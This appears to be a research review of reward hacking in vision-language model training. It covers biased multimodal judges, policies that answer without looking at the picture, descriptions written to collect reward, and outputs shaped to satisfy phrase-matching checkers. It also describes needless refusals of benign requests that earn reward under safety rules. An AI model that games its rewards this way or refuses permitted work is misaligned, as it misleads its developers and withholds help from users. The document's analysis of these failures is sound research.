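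The bias score depends on GPT-4o's labels of which answer is more informative. People agreed with these labels on 91 of 100 sampled pairs from one benchmark and 94 of 100 from the other, so most are probably sound. But the labelling prompt also counted relevance and conciseness as informativeness, so the labels partly reflect which answer reads better. GPT-4o's bias score may also be inflated, because as a judge it is likely to prefer the answers it labelled more informative. This can't fully explain its score, since Llama's is nearly as high.

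The pairs where the less informative answer is better may also be harder. But as with Li and colleagues' reward models, difficulty alone can't explain accuracy below 50%, and all five judges scored well below 50% on these pairs. For GPT-4o, difficulty could explain at most the first 35 points of the drop, from 85.3% to 50%.

Wrong human labels are a more serious problem, because they are concentrated in the smaller group. Suppose the more informative answer is truly better in 75 of 100 pairs, and annotators mislabel 10% of those pairs and 10% of the other 25. Then 30 pairs are labelled as favouring the less informative answer, and a quarter of those labels are wrong. A perfect judge would score 75% on this group and 96% on the other, a measured bias of 21 points. Zou and colleagues found many labelling errors in both benchmarks and corrected them by hand before running their tests. They give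 examples but not the number of corrections, so it is hard to estimate how much of this problem remains.

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids all of these objections by varying only the explanation that came with each answer, while keeping the picture, question and answer the same. The experiment used 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to provoke hallucinations, with 96 wrong answers and 84 correct ones from GPT-5.4 mini. Fourteen judges accepted or rejected each answer individually.

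| Text with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Reasoning written along with the answer | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Generic filler made the judges slightly stricter, so the extra length didn't make them lenient. An ordinary justification worked about as well as a deliberately persuasive argument.

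Explanations made judges more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong. Cai and colleagues measure how well a judge tells the two apart with

d′ = z(share of wrong answers rejected) − z(share of correct answers rejected),

where z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. The average d′ hardly changed. This matters for training, because such leniency largely cancels out when a judge compares two answers that both have explanations. But if the judge scores each answer alone, a wrong answer with an explanation can earn more than the same answer without one, and GRPO would then make explanations more common.

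The effect also varied between judges. The open models rejected about 20 percentage points fewer wrong answers with explanations, while four of the six proprietary models rejected 4 to 13 points fewer. The other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more, although Luna showed the usual effect on a separate dataset. With only 96 wrong answers, a difference of a few points for any single judge could be chance.

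### Seeing the error and missing it anyway

The park bench example shows that a judge can recognise the right answer and still choose the wrong one. In *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often this happens. They changed a visual detail in correct answers, such as a colour or a count, but kept the reasoning intact, so the original and altered versions were about equally informative. They also asked each judge a direct question about the picture.

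Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed to prefer the correct version in 30.5% of comparisons. In 16.4% of all comparisons, it did so despite answering the direct question correctly. For Flex-Judge-VL-7B, a model trained for judging, the figures were 23.5% and 14.1%. These rates are approximate because a model can answer the direct question correctly by luck. They suggest that informativeness is only part of the problem, since these judges accepted false details even when the alternative was just as detailed. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) similarly found that many of 26 tested models neglected either the image or the text.

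### Length, formatting and human votes

More informative answers are usually longer, so Zou and colleagues tried to separate the effect of informativeness from that of length. They had GPT-4o pad the shorter answer in each pair with repetition and wordier phrasing, without adding information, and kept the pairs whose lengths then differed by no more than five words. GPT-4o's informativeness bias fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points, and Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 40.6 to 33.7.

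Length therefore seems to explain part of the bias but not most of it. The estimate of the remaining bias may be too high, though, because padding makes an answer worse. A judge that penalizes repetition would reject the padded answer, which is usually the less informative one, and this would count as informativeness bias. People also gave their preferences on the original answers, before the padding. Shortening the longer answer without removing any facts would be a useful second test.

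People's votes also favour longer answers. Chou, Dunlap and colleagues (2024), in *VisionArena*, analysed 30,000 conversations in which users compared answers from two anonymous VLMs and voted for one. They added style to the Bradley–Terry model, so that the probability that answer 1 wins is

σ(β₁ − β₂ + γ · s),

where β₁ and β₂ are the strengths of the two models, s is the normalised difference in style features such as length, and γ is the weight of each feature. The weight for length was 0.27 overall, 0.46 for captioning and 0.19 for homework questions. A one-unit difference in length therefore multiplied the odds of winning by about 1.3 overall and 1.6 for captions. Bold text had a weight of only 0.05 overall, and lists and headers had almost none.

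The number of named entities, such as people and places, had a weight of 0.13, rising to 0.25 when users asked what something in the picture was. The invented answer in the park-bench example contains such names. But these weights are correlations, and an answer with more names may be better because it identifies more things correctly.

Chou and colleagues suggest that style matters most for captions because most VLMs describe the main contents of a picture well enough. Users called both answers bad in 11% of votes on captions, compared with 31% on homework. When the researchers controlled for style, models with unusually long answers, including InternVL2 and Reka Flash, dropped in the rankings. The researchers suspect some developers of "preference hacking", their term for training models to give long or nicely formatted answers, though rankings can't show what the developers trained for.

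The votes date from 2024, and preferences may have changed as models improved. Arena (2026), a public leaderboard based on such votes, listed 694,202 votes on image questions by March 2026, so a new analysis could use over twenty times as much data. Future analyses should estimate the effects of length and formatting together. In one group of votes on French text chats, *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) found that bold text was associated with 20.4% higher odds of winning, but only 11.0% after controlling for length and language.

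### Correcting the answers before comparing them

One remedy is to have the judge answer the question first and use its own answer as a reference. Zou and colleagues found that this made judges too strict, because they rejected correct details that the reference happened to leave out. Their own method, BIRCH, builds the reference from the answers themselves:

1. The judge checks both answers against the picture, corrects errors and removes unsupported claims, with a note explaining why. In one example, it changed "Boeing 747" to "a commercial airliner" because the picture didn't show the exact model.
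2. It merges the corrected answers into a single reference, which the team calls an anchor.
3. It compares the original answers with the anchor and picks the better one.

The first two steps take one extra call to the model, which roughly doubled the time per pair in the team's test. The table shows GPT-4o's results on MLLM-as-a-Judge.

| Method | Overall accuracy | More informative answer is better | Less informative answer is better | IB |
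|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judging | 66.5 | 85.3 | 26.3 | 59.0 |
| Own answer as reference | 65.1 | 80.7 | 31.8 | 48.9 |
| BIRCH | 75.8 | 90.1 | 45.3 | 44.8 |

The largest improvements were a 17-point reduction in bias and a 9.8-point gain in accuracy, both for Llama-3.2-90B. Even with BIRCH, GPT-4o was right less than half the time on pairs where the less informative answer was better.

BIRCH also relies on the judge's own corrections. In one example, the correct answer said that an influencer in a chart had 5,200 million likes, while a longer answer said 5.2 million. GPT-4o copied the wrong number into the anchor and then chose the wrong answer because it matched the anchor. LLaVA-1.5-13B, whose vision is weaker, gained only 3.3 points in accuracy from BIRCH. In training, a policy could still earn reward with false details that the judge can't detect. *VCap* (2026) similarly argues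 that a judge of captions can't penalise what it can't perceive, so its own biases determine which captions score best.

Another option is to train the judge. Park and colleagues used GRPO to teach a judge to rank correct answers first, answers with only a visual error second, and answers with both visual and reasoning errors last. The trained judge answered the direct question correctly but still misranked the answers at a rate of 7.6%, about half of Flex-Judge's 14.1%. Training a judge this way requires new data, whereas BIRCH works with existing judges.

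### What happens when a policy trains on the judge's scores

None of these experiments used a biased judge's scores to train a policy to answer questions. The closest evidence comes from image captioning, where policies trained with different judges changed in opposite directions.

In *CapRL*, Xing, Dong and colleagues (2025) used several rewards to train Qwen2.5-VL-3B to write captions. When another copy of Qwen2.5-VL-3B was the judge, the policy learned to write long passages unrelated to the picture. When the judge was a version of UnifiedReward, the captions shrank until the policy wrote only ":description". Xing and colleagues attribute the shrinking to UnifiedReward's training on short captions from image-generation datasets.

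In the paper's test of the captions, a language model answered questions from the caption alone. The average score was 39.9 before training, 38.4 after training with UnifiedReward as the judge, and 42.5 with Qwen. The Qwen-trained captions became more useful by this measure despite their irrelevant passages, so Laidlaw's definition wouldn't count them as hacking if the test is taken as the true reward. But the test doesn't directly penalize irrelevant text, which a human reader would mind. Nobody rescored the captions without the irrelevant passages, so condition 1 of the three-condition test is also unconfirmed.

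Xing and colleagues' own reward reached 48.3, although it has an advantage because it uses the same kind of question answering as the test. Even this reward may need protection against long answers. *CapRL++* (2026), a later version, adds a length penalty to stop the policy from writing redundant text to cover more of the questions.

In *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a stronger judge, Gemini 3 Pro, gave each caption an overall score from 0 to 10, and the policy learned to write shorter captions. These had fewer invented details but left out more of what the picture showed, and the policy's average on a captioning benchmark fell from 69.5 to 65.8. When the judge instead listed differences between the caption and a reference caption and checked each against the picture, one version of the resulting reward raised the average to 71.5.

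We therefore can't use a judge's preference for informative answers in side-by-side comparisons to predict which way training will go. Extra detail may stand out more when a judge compares two answers, and mistakes more when it scores one caption alone, but the judges and tasks also differed. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) notes that in text models, a reward based purely on length reproduced most of the gain from human-feedback training, and that there is no clean equivalent result for VLMs.

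To apply the three-condition test to informativeness bias, researchers would have to train a policy on the judge's scores, have people check its claims against the pictures throughout training, and rescore finished answers with the false details removed. The comparison run could use a reward that checks each claim against the picture. Some questions should ask for details the picture doesn't show, such as the park's name, so that the correct answer is that the picture doesn't show it.

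## Policies that learn to answer without looking

Checking answers against a key avoids a judge's preference for informative wording, but the key contains only the final answer. A policy that picks the right option therefore gets the same reward whether it used the image or guessed from the question.

In *Thinking with Deltas*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on mathematics questions, then removed the picture from a question about a square with a perimeter of 20, which asked for the area of a shaded parallelogram. The policy calculated 12.5, found no such option, and chose 25, which was correct. A policy that habitually answers without the visual evidence a question calls for has a visual shortcut. It is debatable whether a correct answer reached this way counts as reward hacking, since the answer is what the developer asked for, but the habit will fail on questions that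 cannot be answered without the picture.

### When guessing pays

A reward for the final answer favours reading the picture if that gives the right answer more often than guessing from the text. It can favour guessing when the text is enough to answer most questions and the model sometimes misreads the picture.

Suppose that 90% of the training questions contain enough text to answer them. On these, a policy is right 90% of the time from the text alone, but only 85% of the time when it also uses the picture, because it sometimes misreads a label. On the other 10%, it is right 60% of the time with the picture and 25% of the time by guessing among four options. Its average accuracy is then

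with the picture: 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.825
from the text alone: 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.835.

If the policy can't tell which questions can be answered from the text alone, it earns slightly more by ignoring every picture. If the text were enough for only 80% of the questions, it would earn more by using the pictures (0.80, compared with 0.77 for ignoring them). The same reward can therefore encourage or discourage a shortcut, depending on the mix of questions.

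GRPO does little to correct this. It compares outputs for the same question, so when all of them are right, each has an advantage of zero and the policy learns nothing from that question. Questions that the policy can reliably answer from the text alone therefore don't train it to use the image.

### Removing the picture after training

Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B in two separate runs, one with GRPO and one with a variant called DAPO, rewarding only correct answers. They tested both policies on six mostly mathematical benchmarks, using the original pictures, plain black or white pictures, or no pictures. The table shows average accuracy. The untrained model scored 43.0% with the original pictures.

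| Picture at test time | Trained with GRPO | Trained with DAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.0 | 55.8 |
| Black or white | 59.8 | 55.4 |
| None | 58.3 | 56.3 |

Gao and colleagues conclude that the policies had become "blind reasoners" and call this reward hacking. The table shows that these benchmarks are a poor test of whether a policy uses pictures, since a policy can score 58% without any, but it doesn't show that the policies ignore pictures when they have them. As with the judges in the last section, the difference in accuracy is a net figure, so pictures could correct some answers and spoil others with little effect on the total.

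The table also lacks the most useful comparison, the untrained model's score without pictures. If that was close to 43%, training didn't create the shortcut. The nearest substitute is a test in which Gao and colleagues hid parts of each picture, which lowered the untrained model's score from 42.9% to 27.5%. This suggests the untrained model depended on pictures more than the trained policies did. But a partly hidden diagram can mislead a model in ways that a blank one can't, so it might have scored well above 27.5% with no picture.

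Even a real rise in accuracy without the picture could come from better reasoning rather than from learning to ignore the picture. A policy that gets better at algebra will answer more questions correctly with or without the diagram. Some of the questions can be answered without a picture, such as a chemistry question about ammonia that any student who knew the reaction could answer.

One of Gao and colleagues' examples raises a different doubt, because it may not show the linguistic shortcut it is meant to illustrate. The question was about a bar chart of items sold in several shops. Without the chart, the policy named items called "Mill", "Cop" and "Dot" and gave sales figures for them, and nearly all of these matched what it read when it had the chart. Gao and colleagues describe the numbers as hallucinated, but language patterns alone could not predict that an item called "Mill" had sales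 of 6 and 3. The policy may have memorised the chart from earlier training, which would be a separate problem, or the numbers may have slipped in when the researchers used another model to shorten the transcripts.

### Rewarding a description of the picture

If a reward for the answer leaves the policy free not to look, a developer can also reward evidence of looking. Xia, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Visionary-R1*, made the policy describe the picture before it reasoned and answered. The language-model part of the policy then received only the description and had to answer the question from it. If it succeeded, the description earned a reward. The total was

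R = answer reward + format reward + 0.1 × description reward,

where each reward is 0 or 1.

The small weight on the description reward makes little difference when every answer in a group is right and properly formatted. Outputs in such a group score 2.1 if the description is sufficient and 2.0 if it isn't, but after GRPO's rescaling, the description affects the update as much as it would with a weight of 1. In groups that contain both right and wrong answers, the answer reward dominates.

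Xia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on about 273,000 questions. On MathVista, a benchmark of visual mathematics, accuracy was 61.5% before training, 61.8% after ordinary GRPO and 69.4% after training with their method. On MMStar, which tests perception and reasoning more generally, the corresponding figures were 52.4%, 54.3% and 66.5%.

In smaller runs, Xia and colleagues separated the effect of writing a description from the effect of rewarding it. They trained the policy on questions about charts for the first two columns of the table and on questions about everyday scenes for the other two.

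| Training | MathVista | MathVision | MMStar | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5 | 19.1 | 52.4 | 82.1 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 59.0 | 18.2 | 54.2 | 82.6 |
| With a description | 62.6 | 20.9 | 60.4 | 85.5 |
| With a rewarded description | 64.6 | 22.7 | 62.9 | 87.6 |

Asking for a description, even without rewarding it, produced about 60% to 70% of the improvement over GRPO. Rewarding the description added about two more points on each benchmark.

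These gains are only indirect evidence about shortcuts. Xia and colleagues inferred that ordinary GRPO ignored the picture mainly from the short, uninformative reasoning it produced. But a policy can read a chart and say little about it, and they didn't test it without pictures. The description may also have helped by giving the model more text before it answered.

### Checking the description in a second pass

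*Vision-SR1* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar check but gives it more influence. In the first pass, the policy sees the picture and writes a description, its reasoning and an answer. In the second, the same policy answers again from the question and description alone. A correct second answer earns a separate reward. The method calculates an advantage for each pass and weights the two equally in the loss, so that success in one can't hide failure in the other.

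The second pass adds fairly little training time because it needs no other model. In one comparison, 20 training steps took about 13 hours with the second pass and 10.5 hours without it.

Li and colleagues trained three models on about 47,000 questions and compared them with runs that used the same data but rewarded only the answer. The scores are averages over seven benchmarks.

| Model | Untrained | Answer reward only | Both rewards |
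|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 35.5 | 47.1 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.5 | 50.7 | 52.2 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 44.4 | 46.0 | 49.5 |

For the two Qwen models, the second reward added less than two points to a much larger gain from the answer reward. Part of that larger gain probably has little to do with seeing or reasoning. On HallusionBench, which uses yes/no questions, the untrained 3B model scored 27.1%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so many of its answers may have been in a form that the grader couldn't use. Training with the answer reward alone raised this score to 67.4%, an increase that accounts for half of the model's average gain.

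Li and colleagues also measured shortcuts more directly with the Language Shortcut Rate, the share of all questions that the policy answers correctly but another VLM, Gemini-2.5-flash, can't answer correctly from the policy's description. For the 3B model, the unweighted average over the seven benchmarks was 8.4% with the second reward and 9.1% without it. For the 7B model, it was 8.7% in both cases. (The paper gives averages of 9.8% and 10.1% for the 7B model, which don't match the individual benchmark scores unless they are weighted.) The second reward lowered the 7B model's rate on three benchmarks, raised it on three and left it the same on one.

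The second reward made answers slightly more accurate but barely changed the rate used to detect shortcuts. That rate is a rough measure. It can include cases where the policy writes a poor description but still looks at the picture while it reasons. It can also miss real shortcuts, because Gemini may guess the answer from the question and make an empty description look sufficient.

Results on a test called ViLP are another reason for caution about blaming the answer reward. For some of the test's pictures, a model that relied only on language habits would answer the question wrongly. The 7B Qwen model scored 45.1% before training, 51.3% after training with the answer reward alone, and 52.6% after training with both rewards. If answer-only training had mainly taught the model to guess from the question, its score should have fallen.

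### How a description can earn its reward without describing

Xia and colleagues saw one way to exploit the description reward in their experiments. When they lowered the KL penalty weight from 0.04 to 0.008, the policy began to write a short chain of reasoning in place of the description and left the reasoning section empty. This makes the second question easy because the description already works out the answer.

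With a constant weight of 0.04, the policy's output instead grew extremely long partway through training and then became meaningless. Xia and colleagues solved both problems by starting at 0.04 and lowering the weight towards zero along a cosine curve. This schedule accounted for much of their result. On MathVista, their method scored 64.6% with the schedule and 60.9% with a constant weight of 0.04, compared with 59.0% for ordinary GRPO.

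They also told the description-checking model to reject any text containing answers, explanations or words such as "because". This catches explicit reasoning, but a policy can state its answer as an observation. If the question is how many shipments had 56 boxes, "no shipment in the plot has 56 boxes" reads like a description. It would earn the reward even if the policy had guessed the answer without looking at the plot, since neither method compares the description with the picture.

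The reward is also least useful on the questions where a shortcut works best. Suppose the policy can answer a question correctly 90% of the time from its text alone. An empty description then earns the reward 90% of the time, and a perfect description can add only 10 percentage points. On a question that the text doesn't help with, a good description can raise success from 25% to nearly 100%.

To correct for questions that the policy can answer from text alone, developers using ordinary GRPO would have to remove those questions or give them less weight. Lowering the reward for each question by the success rate without a description has no effect, because any amount that is the same for all outputs to a question cancels out.

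Vision-SR1's loss, as Li and colleagues define it, applies the second reward to the words that the policy writes in the second pass, when it has no picture. Some of the training may therefore teach the policy to answer better without seeing the picture. This is harmless if the policy relies on a faithful description, but the reward also reinforces lucky guesses.

### Shuffling the frames of a video

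The experiments so far compare policies before and after training. In *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, Xu (2026) followed a policy during training to find out when a shortcut appears. The model, Qwen3-VL-8B, was rewarded mainly for answering questions about videos correctly, with a small part of the reward for using the right format.

Xu computes a visual-hacking score from 640 multiple-choice questions that weren't in the training data. The model answers each question twice, once with the original video and once with its frames in random order. The score is the share of answers that stay the same. Xu interprets a high score as a sign that the model isn't using the video.

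The score was between 0.75 and 0.78 for about the first 16 training steps. It then rose to about 0.91 by roughly step 24 and stayed there. A second run with a different random seed rose over the same steps to almost the same level. With 640 questions, chance can't explain a rise of this size.

The meaning of the rise is less clear, because an unchanged answer isn't necessarily a sign of a shortcut. Xu chose questions about the order or progress of events, but such questions don't always require the frames in order. If the question is what a boy did after falling over, and only one of the five options appears in the video, a model can find it from the shuffled frames. The score was already above 0.75 before the supposed shortcut formed, so most answers never depended on frame order.

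Training also makes a model more confident, and a confident model changes its answers less under any disturbance. The score could therefore rise even if the model used the video exactly as before. Xu could test this by rewording the questions without changing their meaning. If answers became more stable under rewording during the same training steps, the rise would have little to do with how the model uses the video.

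### A penalty that can favour wrong answers

To discourage the shortcut, Xu subtracted a penalty from the reward:

r = 0.9a + 0.1f − λh,

where a is 1 for a correct answer and f is 1 for the correct format. The penalty term h is 1 if the answer is correct and also stays the same after shuffling, and λ sets the penalty's strength. Wrong answers never incur the penalty. For properly formatted answers, the rewards are as follows (the column for λ = 0.5 is only for comparison, as Xu didn't test that value).

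| Answer | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, changes after shuffling | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct, stays the same | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| Wrong | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

When λ is above 0.9, a wrong answer gets a higher reward than a correct answer that stays the same after shuffling. Both values of λ that Xu tested are above 0.9.

GRPO magnifies the problem. Suppose shuffling doesn't matter for a question, and six of eight outputs answer it correctly. At λ = 1, the six correct outputs get a reward of 0 and the two wrong ones get 0.1. The advantages are −0.58 for the correct answers and +1.73 for the wrong ones, so GRPO pushes the policy towards wrong answers as strongly as it would if the reward gap were large.

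The penalty lowered the visual-hacking score from 0.91 to 0.67 at λ = 1 and 0.48 at λ = 2, but accuracy on the original videos also fell, from 0.82 to 0.61 and 0.55. Xu argues that the shortcut had inflated accuracy and that the penalty removed that inflation.

Besides accuracy and the visual-hacking score, Xu's paper reports the share of answers that were both correct and unchanged. Subtraction gives the shares that were correct but changed, wrong but unchanged, and both wrong and changed.

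| Share of the test questions | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, unchanged | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Correct, changed | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Wrong, unchanged | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Wrong, changed | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.35 |

Between λ = 0 and λ = 2, the share of answers that changed after the frames were shuffled rose by 0.43, with 0.13 coming from answers that were correct on the original video and 0.30 from answers that were wrong. Most of the fall in the visual-hacking score therefore came from wrong answers. This is more consistent with the model optimizing the reward formula than with it learning to use the video.

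The rise in correct answers that depend on frame order, from 0.04 to 0.17, is more encouraging. But the policy could also have avoided the penalty by recognising scrambled videos and switching to a different answer. The visual-hacking score can't show whether this happened, because it uses the same kind of shuffling as the penalty. It would help to replace the video with one in which the events happen in a different order and check whether the model gives the new correct answer.

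### Early and late penalties

Xu also tested whether the timing of the penalty matters. Three runs started from different points in the no-penalty training and continued for 50 more steps with the penalty at λ = 1. In the run that started before the rise, the visual-hacking score fell to 0.60. The score ended at about 0.74 to 0.78 in the run that started during the rise, and stayed between 0.78 and 0.88 in the run that started afterwards. Xu concludes that there is a critical window for intervention.

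Early intervention worked better in these runs, but in another of Xu's runs, with a penalty of strength 1 from the first step, the score still climbed to about 0.89 before falling to 0.67. A penalty introduced slightly later apparently did prevent the rise. Xu ran each setting with a penalty only once, so variation between runs might explain this. The run penalized from the first step also had 150 steps in which to recover, so the late intervention may have needed more than its 50.

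Xu presents the work as a case study of one model and one kind of penalty. A useful next step would be to repeat the experiment with several seeds and a penalty weaker than 0.9, so that correct answers always earn more than wrong ones.

Gao and colleagues' remedy also compares outputs on original and altered pictures, but leaves the reward for correct answers unchanged. It adds a small bonus when the policy's word probabilities differ between the original picture and one with parts hidden, and a small penalty when they differ between the original and a slightly noisy version. With GRPO, the two terms together raised average accuracy on the six benchmarks from 62.0% to 65.2%. The bonus alone gave 64.0%, and the penalty alone gave 63.0%.

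A policy can exploit this bonus too, by writing something strange whenever part of a picture is missing, without using complete pictures any better. Gao and colleagues added a penalty for very uncertain outputs, which rules out the simplest version of this exploit. The higher accuracy suggests that the policy learned something useful, but they ran the blank-picture test only on the policies trained without the remedy.

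### Losing sight of the picture during long reasoning

A policy can also use the picture at first, then rely on it less as its reasoning gets longer. Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, call this visual forgetting. They interrupted three trained reasoning models at various points and made them answer immediately. Accuracy rose with the first part of the reasoning, then levelled off and sometimes fell. On MMStar and HallusionBench, final accuracy was more than two points below its peak.

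They also had GPT-5 classify one model's mistakes, and it attributed 55% to misreading the picture and 33% to faulty logic. Many of the misreadings disappeared when the model had to answer earlier. A mistake counted as corrected if any of several early stops gave the right answer, so lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions would inflate the count.

Better evidence comes from an experiment by Tian and colleagues. The models' attention to the picture, a rough measure of how much it influences each new word, declined as they reasoned. When the researchers inserted the picture again at four places, attention jumped and final accuracy rose by about 1.5 points. A policy that had learned to ignore the picture would be less likely to benefit from seeing it again.

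Visual forgetting isn't reward hacking by the three-condition test. It fails the first condition because losing track of the picture makes the final answer worse, which lowers the reward. A visual shortcut, by contrast, keeps the reward high, and stopping the reasoning early wouldn't fix it.

Tian and colleagues' remedy, VAPO, tests how well the policy perceives the image while it reasons. GPT-5 first writes true and false claims about each picture without seeing the question. During training, VAPO interrupts the policy's reasoning at 20 random points and has it judge whether one of the claims is true. The perception reward is the share of correct judgments, with later ones weighted more heavily. This reward has one tenth the weight of the answer reward and is added only when the final answer is correct.

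That last rule guards against a policy that keeps its perception score high by barely reasoning, which would leave it little time to forget the picture. With the rule, this works only if the short reasoning still leads to the right answer. On easy questions it often will, so the policy may still learn to reason less there. The claims also test only whether the policy can see the picture, so a high score doesn't guarantee that it uses the picture for its answer.

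The trained 7B model averaged 51.1% on six mathematics benchmarks and 63.1% on four general ones, against 49.1% and 59.9% for the best earlier model of its size in the comparison. The earlier models were trained differently, so these differences don't isolate the effect of the perception reward. Tian and colleagues also varied the number of test points from 0, which is ordinary GRPO, to 20, and average accuracy rose as the number increased. *Visually-Guided Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) describes a later method that doesn't need GPT-5. It uses the policy's internal states to find the words that depend most on the picture and gives them more weight in training.

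### Preference training that ignores the picture

Developers can also train a policy directly on preference data, without a separate reward model or an answer key. The policy learns to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. Like the reward models trained on POVID, it can lower its loss without using the picture if the wording alone identifies the rejected answer.

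A policy can learn to answer without looking when the wording of the paired answers reveals which one was rejected. Removing questions that can be answered from the text alone wouldn't help, because even a question that depends entirely on the picture can come with a rejected answer that is recognizable from its wording. A better remedy is to include pairs in which the same two answers appear with different pictures and the preference reverses. "The jacket is blue" would be the preferred answer for one photograph and the rejected answer for another, so the wording alone could no longer predict the label.

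## Refusals, invented evidence and other outputs that satisfy a checker

A model can also earn reward without using the picture when the checker is a short program that looks for certain phrases. Refusals are the simplest case, because a program can detect "I cannot assist" without knowing what the picture shows. If refusals score well, a policy can learn to refuse harmless requests. Yao and colleagues studied this with questions that a VLM should sometimes answer and sometimes refuse.

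The researchers took pictures and questions from existing safety benchmarks and sorted them into benign, risky and ambiguous. They fine-tuned four sizes of Qwen3-VL, from 2 to 32 billion parameters, on 2,439 example answers, then trained each model with GRPO on 649 benign and risky questions. They used a 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL to judge the outputs on 320 test questions, 239 of them benign.

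### Three rewards for the same questions

The team compared three rewards, R1 to R3. A program counts an output as a refusal if it contains any of about ten set phrases, and the points depend on the question's label. R2 and R3 use the same points for this part.

| Question | R1: refuse | R1: answer | R2 and R3: refuse | R2 and R3: answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 | +1.0 | −1.25 |
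| Benign | −1.5 | +1.5 | −0.75 | +0.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 | −0.1 | +0.25 |

R1 adds almost nothing to these points, so all answers to a benign question score about the same. R2 also adds 3√c, where c is the share of a reference answer's words that appear in the output. R3 adds two terms for visual evidence. Before training, a VLM listed the things visible in each picture, about 19 on average. An output gains up to 0.75 points for mentioning them and loses up to 1.6 for content words in neither the list nor the reference. All three rewards subtract 0.01 points per word, subtract 0.3 for heavy repetition and add 0.1 if the output is longer than five words.

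Yao and colleagues describe three kinds of failure. The first is needless refusal, which they call decision hacking. In a hypothetical example, a user uploads a photo of a kitchen knife and asks how to sharpen it, and the question is labeled "ambiguous". The reference response for such a question is an answer with a short safety note, but refusing earns 2.0 points under R1, while answering earns only 0.5.

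The second is evidence hacking, in which an output mentions visual details to collect reward without using them properly. The earlier chart answer with made-up evidence is one example, but the details can also be real. The team's instructions to a VLM judge include the example "I cannot assist. The image contains knives", which names something in the picture but doesn't engage with the question.

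The third is reward-form hacking, where the policy gives the same template whatever the input. To provoke it, the team built an extreme reward that gave 5 points for the exact sentence "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request", 1 point for other outputs containing "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 for everything else.

### Why R1 does badly even on clear questions

Yao and colleagues deliberately made R1 asymmetric. Refusing a risky question raises the reward by 6 points, while refusing a benign one lowers it by only 3, so a policy that can't tell them apart would do better to refuse whenever the chance of risk is above one third. GRPO largely removes this bias because it divides by the spread of rewards among outputs to the same question. If half the outputs refuse, the advantages are about +1 and −1 for both kinds of question. The division doesn't remove the bias on ambiguous questions,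 because the worse behaviour gets the higher score on those.

But the clean runs, which contained no ambiguous questions, also had high rates of hacking. The length penalty may partly explain this. Under R1, a vague six-word answer to a benign question scores 1.54 points, while a helpful 80-word answer scores 0.80. When every output in a group is an answer, their rewards differ almost entirely because of length, and GRPO enlarges the difference. Under the judge's instructions, generic answers count as hacking, so some of the hacking under R1 could be curt answers rather than refusals.

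R2 can reverse that order. If the helpful answer contains 36% of the reference's words and the vague one 4%, the helpful answer earns 1.60 and the vague one 1.14. Yao and colleagues credit R2 with preventing over-refusal as a shortcut to reward, but on the clean questions it may have helped mainly by making substantive answers score higher than brief ones. Counting how many of the hacking labels went to refusals and how many to vague answers would settle this. The overall refusal rate wouldn't settle it, because that rate includes correct refusals of risky questions.

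### Larger models and more informative rewards

The hacking rate is the share of a trained model's outputs that the judge labeled as hacking. The judge also scored the outputs of the starting model and the trained model side by side, from 0 to 10. The last two columns give the results of that comparison for R2.

| Model size | Hacking rate, R1 | Hacking rate, R2 | Hacking rate, R3 | Average change in score, R2 | Outputs that scored lower, R2 |
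|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% | +0.21 | 40.0% |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% | +0.48 | 35.3% |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% | +0.01 | 41.7% |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% | +0.22 | 26.4% |

Larger models had lower hacking rates under every reward, but most of the improvement under R1 came before 8B. Going from 8B to 32B reduced the rate by only 0.8 points, or about three test questions. The rate was lower under R2 than under R1 at every size. At 2B the difference was 17 points, which is far too large to be chance.

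It is less clear that larger models resist hacking better during training, because they may have started with fewer bad outputs. Yao and colleagues don't report the models' hacking rates before training, so we can't tell how much hacking the training added.

Under R1, the 32B model's average score was 0.64 points below its starting model's, and 54.9% of its outputs scored lower than before. Since only 18.3% counted as hacking, at least 36.6% of all outputs scored lower without being labelled as hacks. Some of these drops may mean little, because even a tiny decrease counts. The same applies to the 26.4% of outputs that scored lower under R2, which Yao and colleagues present as harm hidden by a positive average. Scoring two sets of outputs from the same starting model would show how often the judge's scores drop when the model hasn't changed.

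The comparison wasn't blind either. The judge's instructions identified which output came from the baseline and which from the trained model, and always put the baseline first. The judge also saw a reference answer. R2 rewards word overlap with such references, so some of its advantage could come from using similar wording to the reference.

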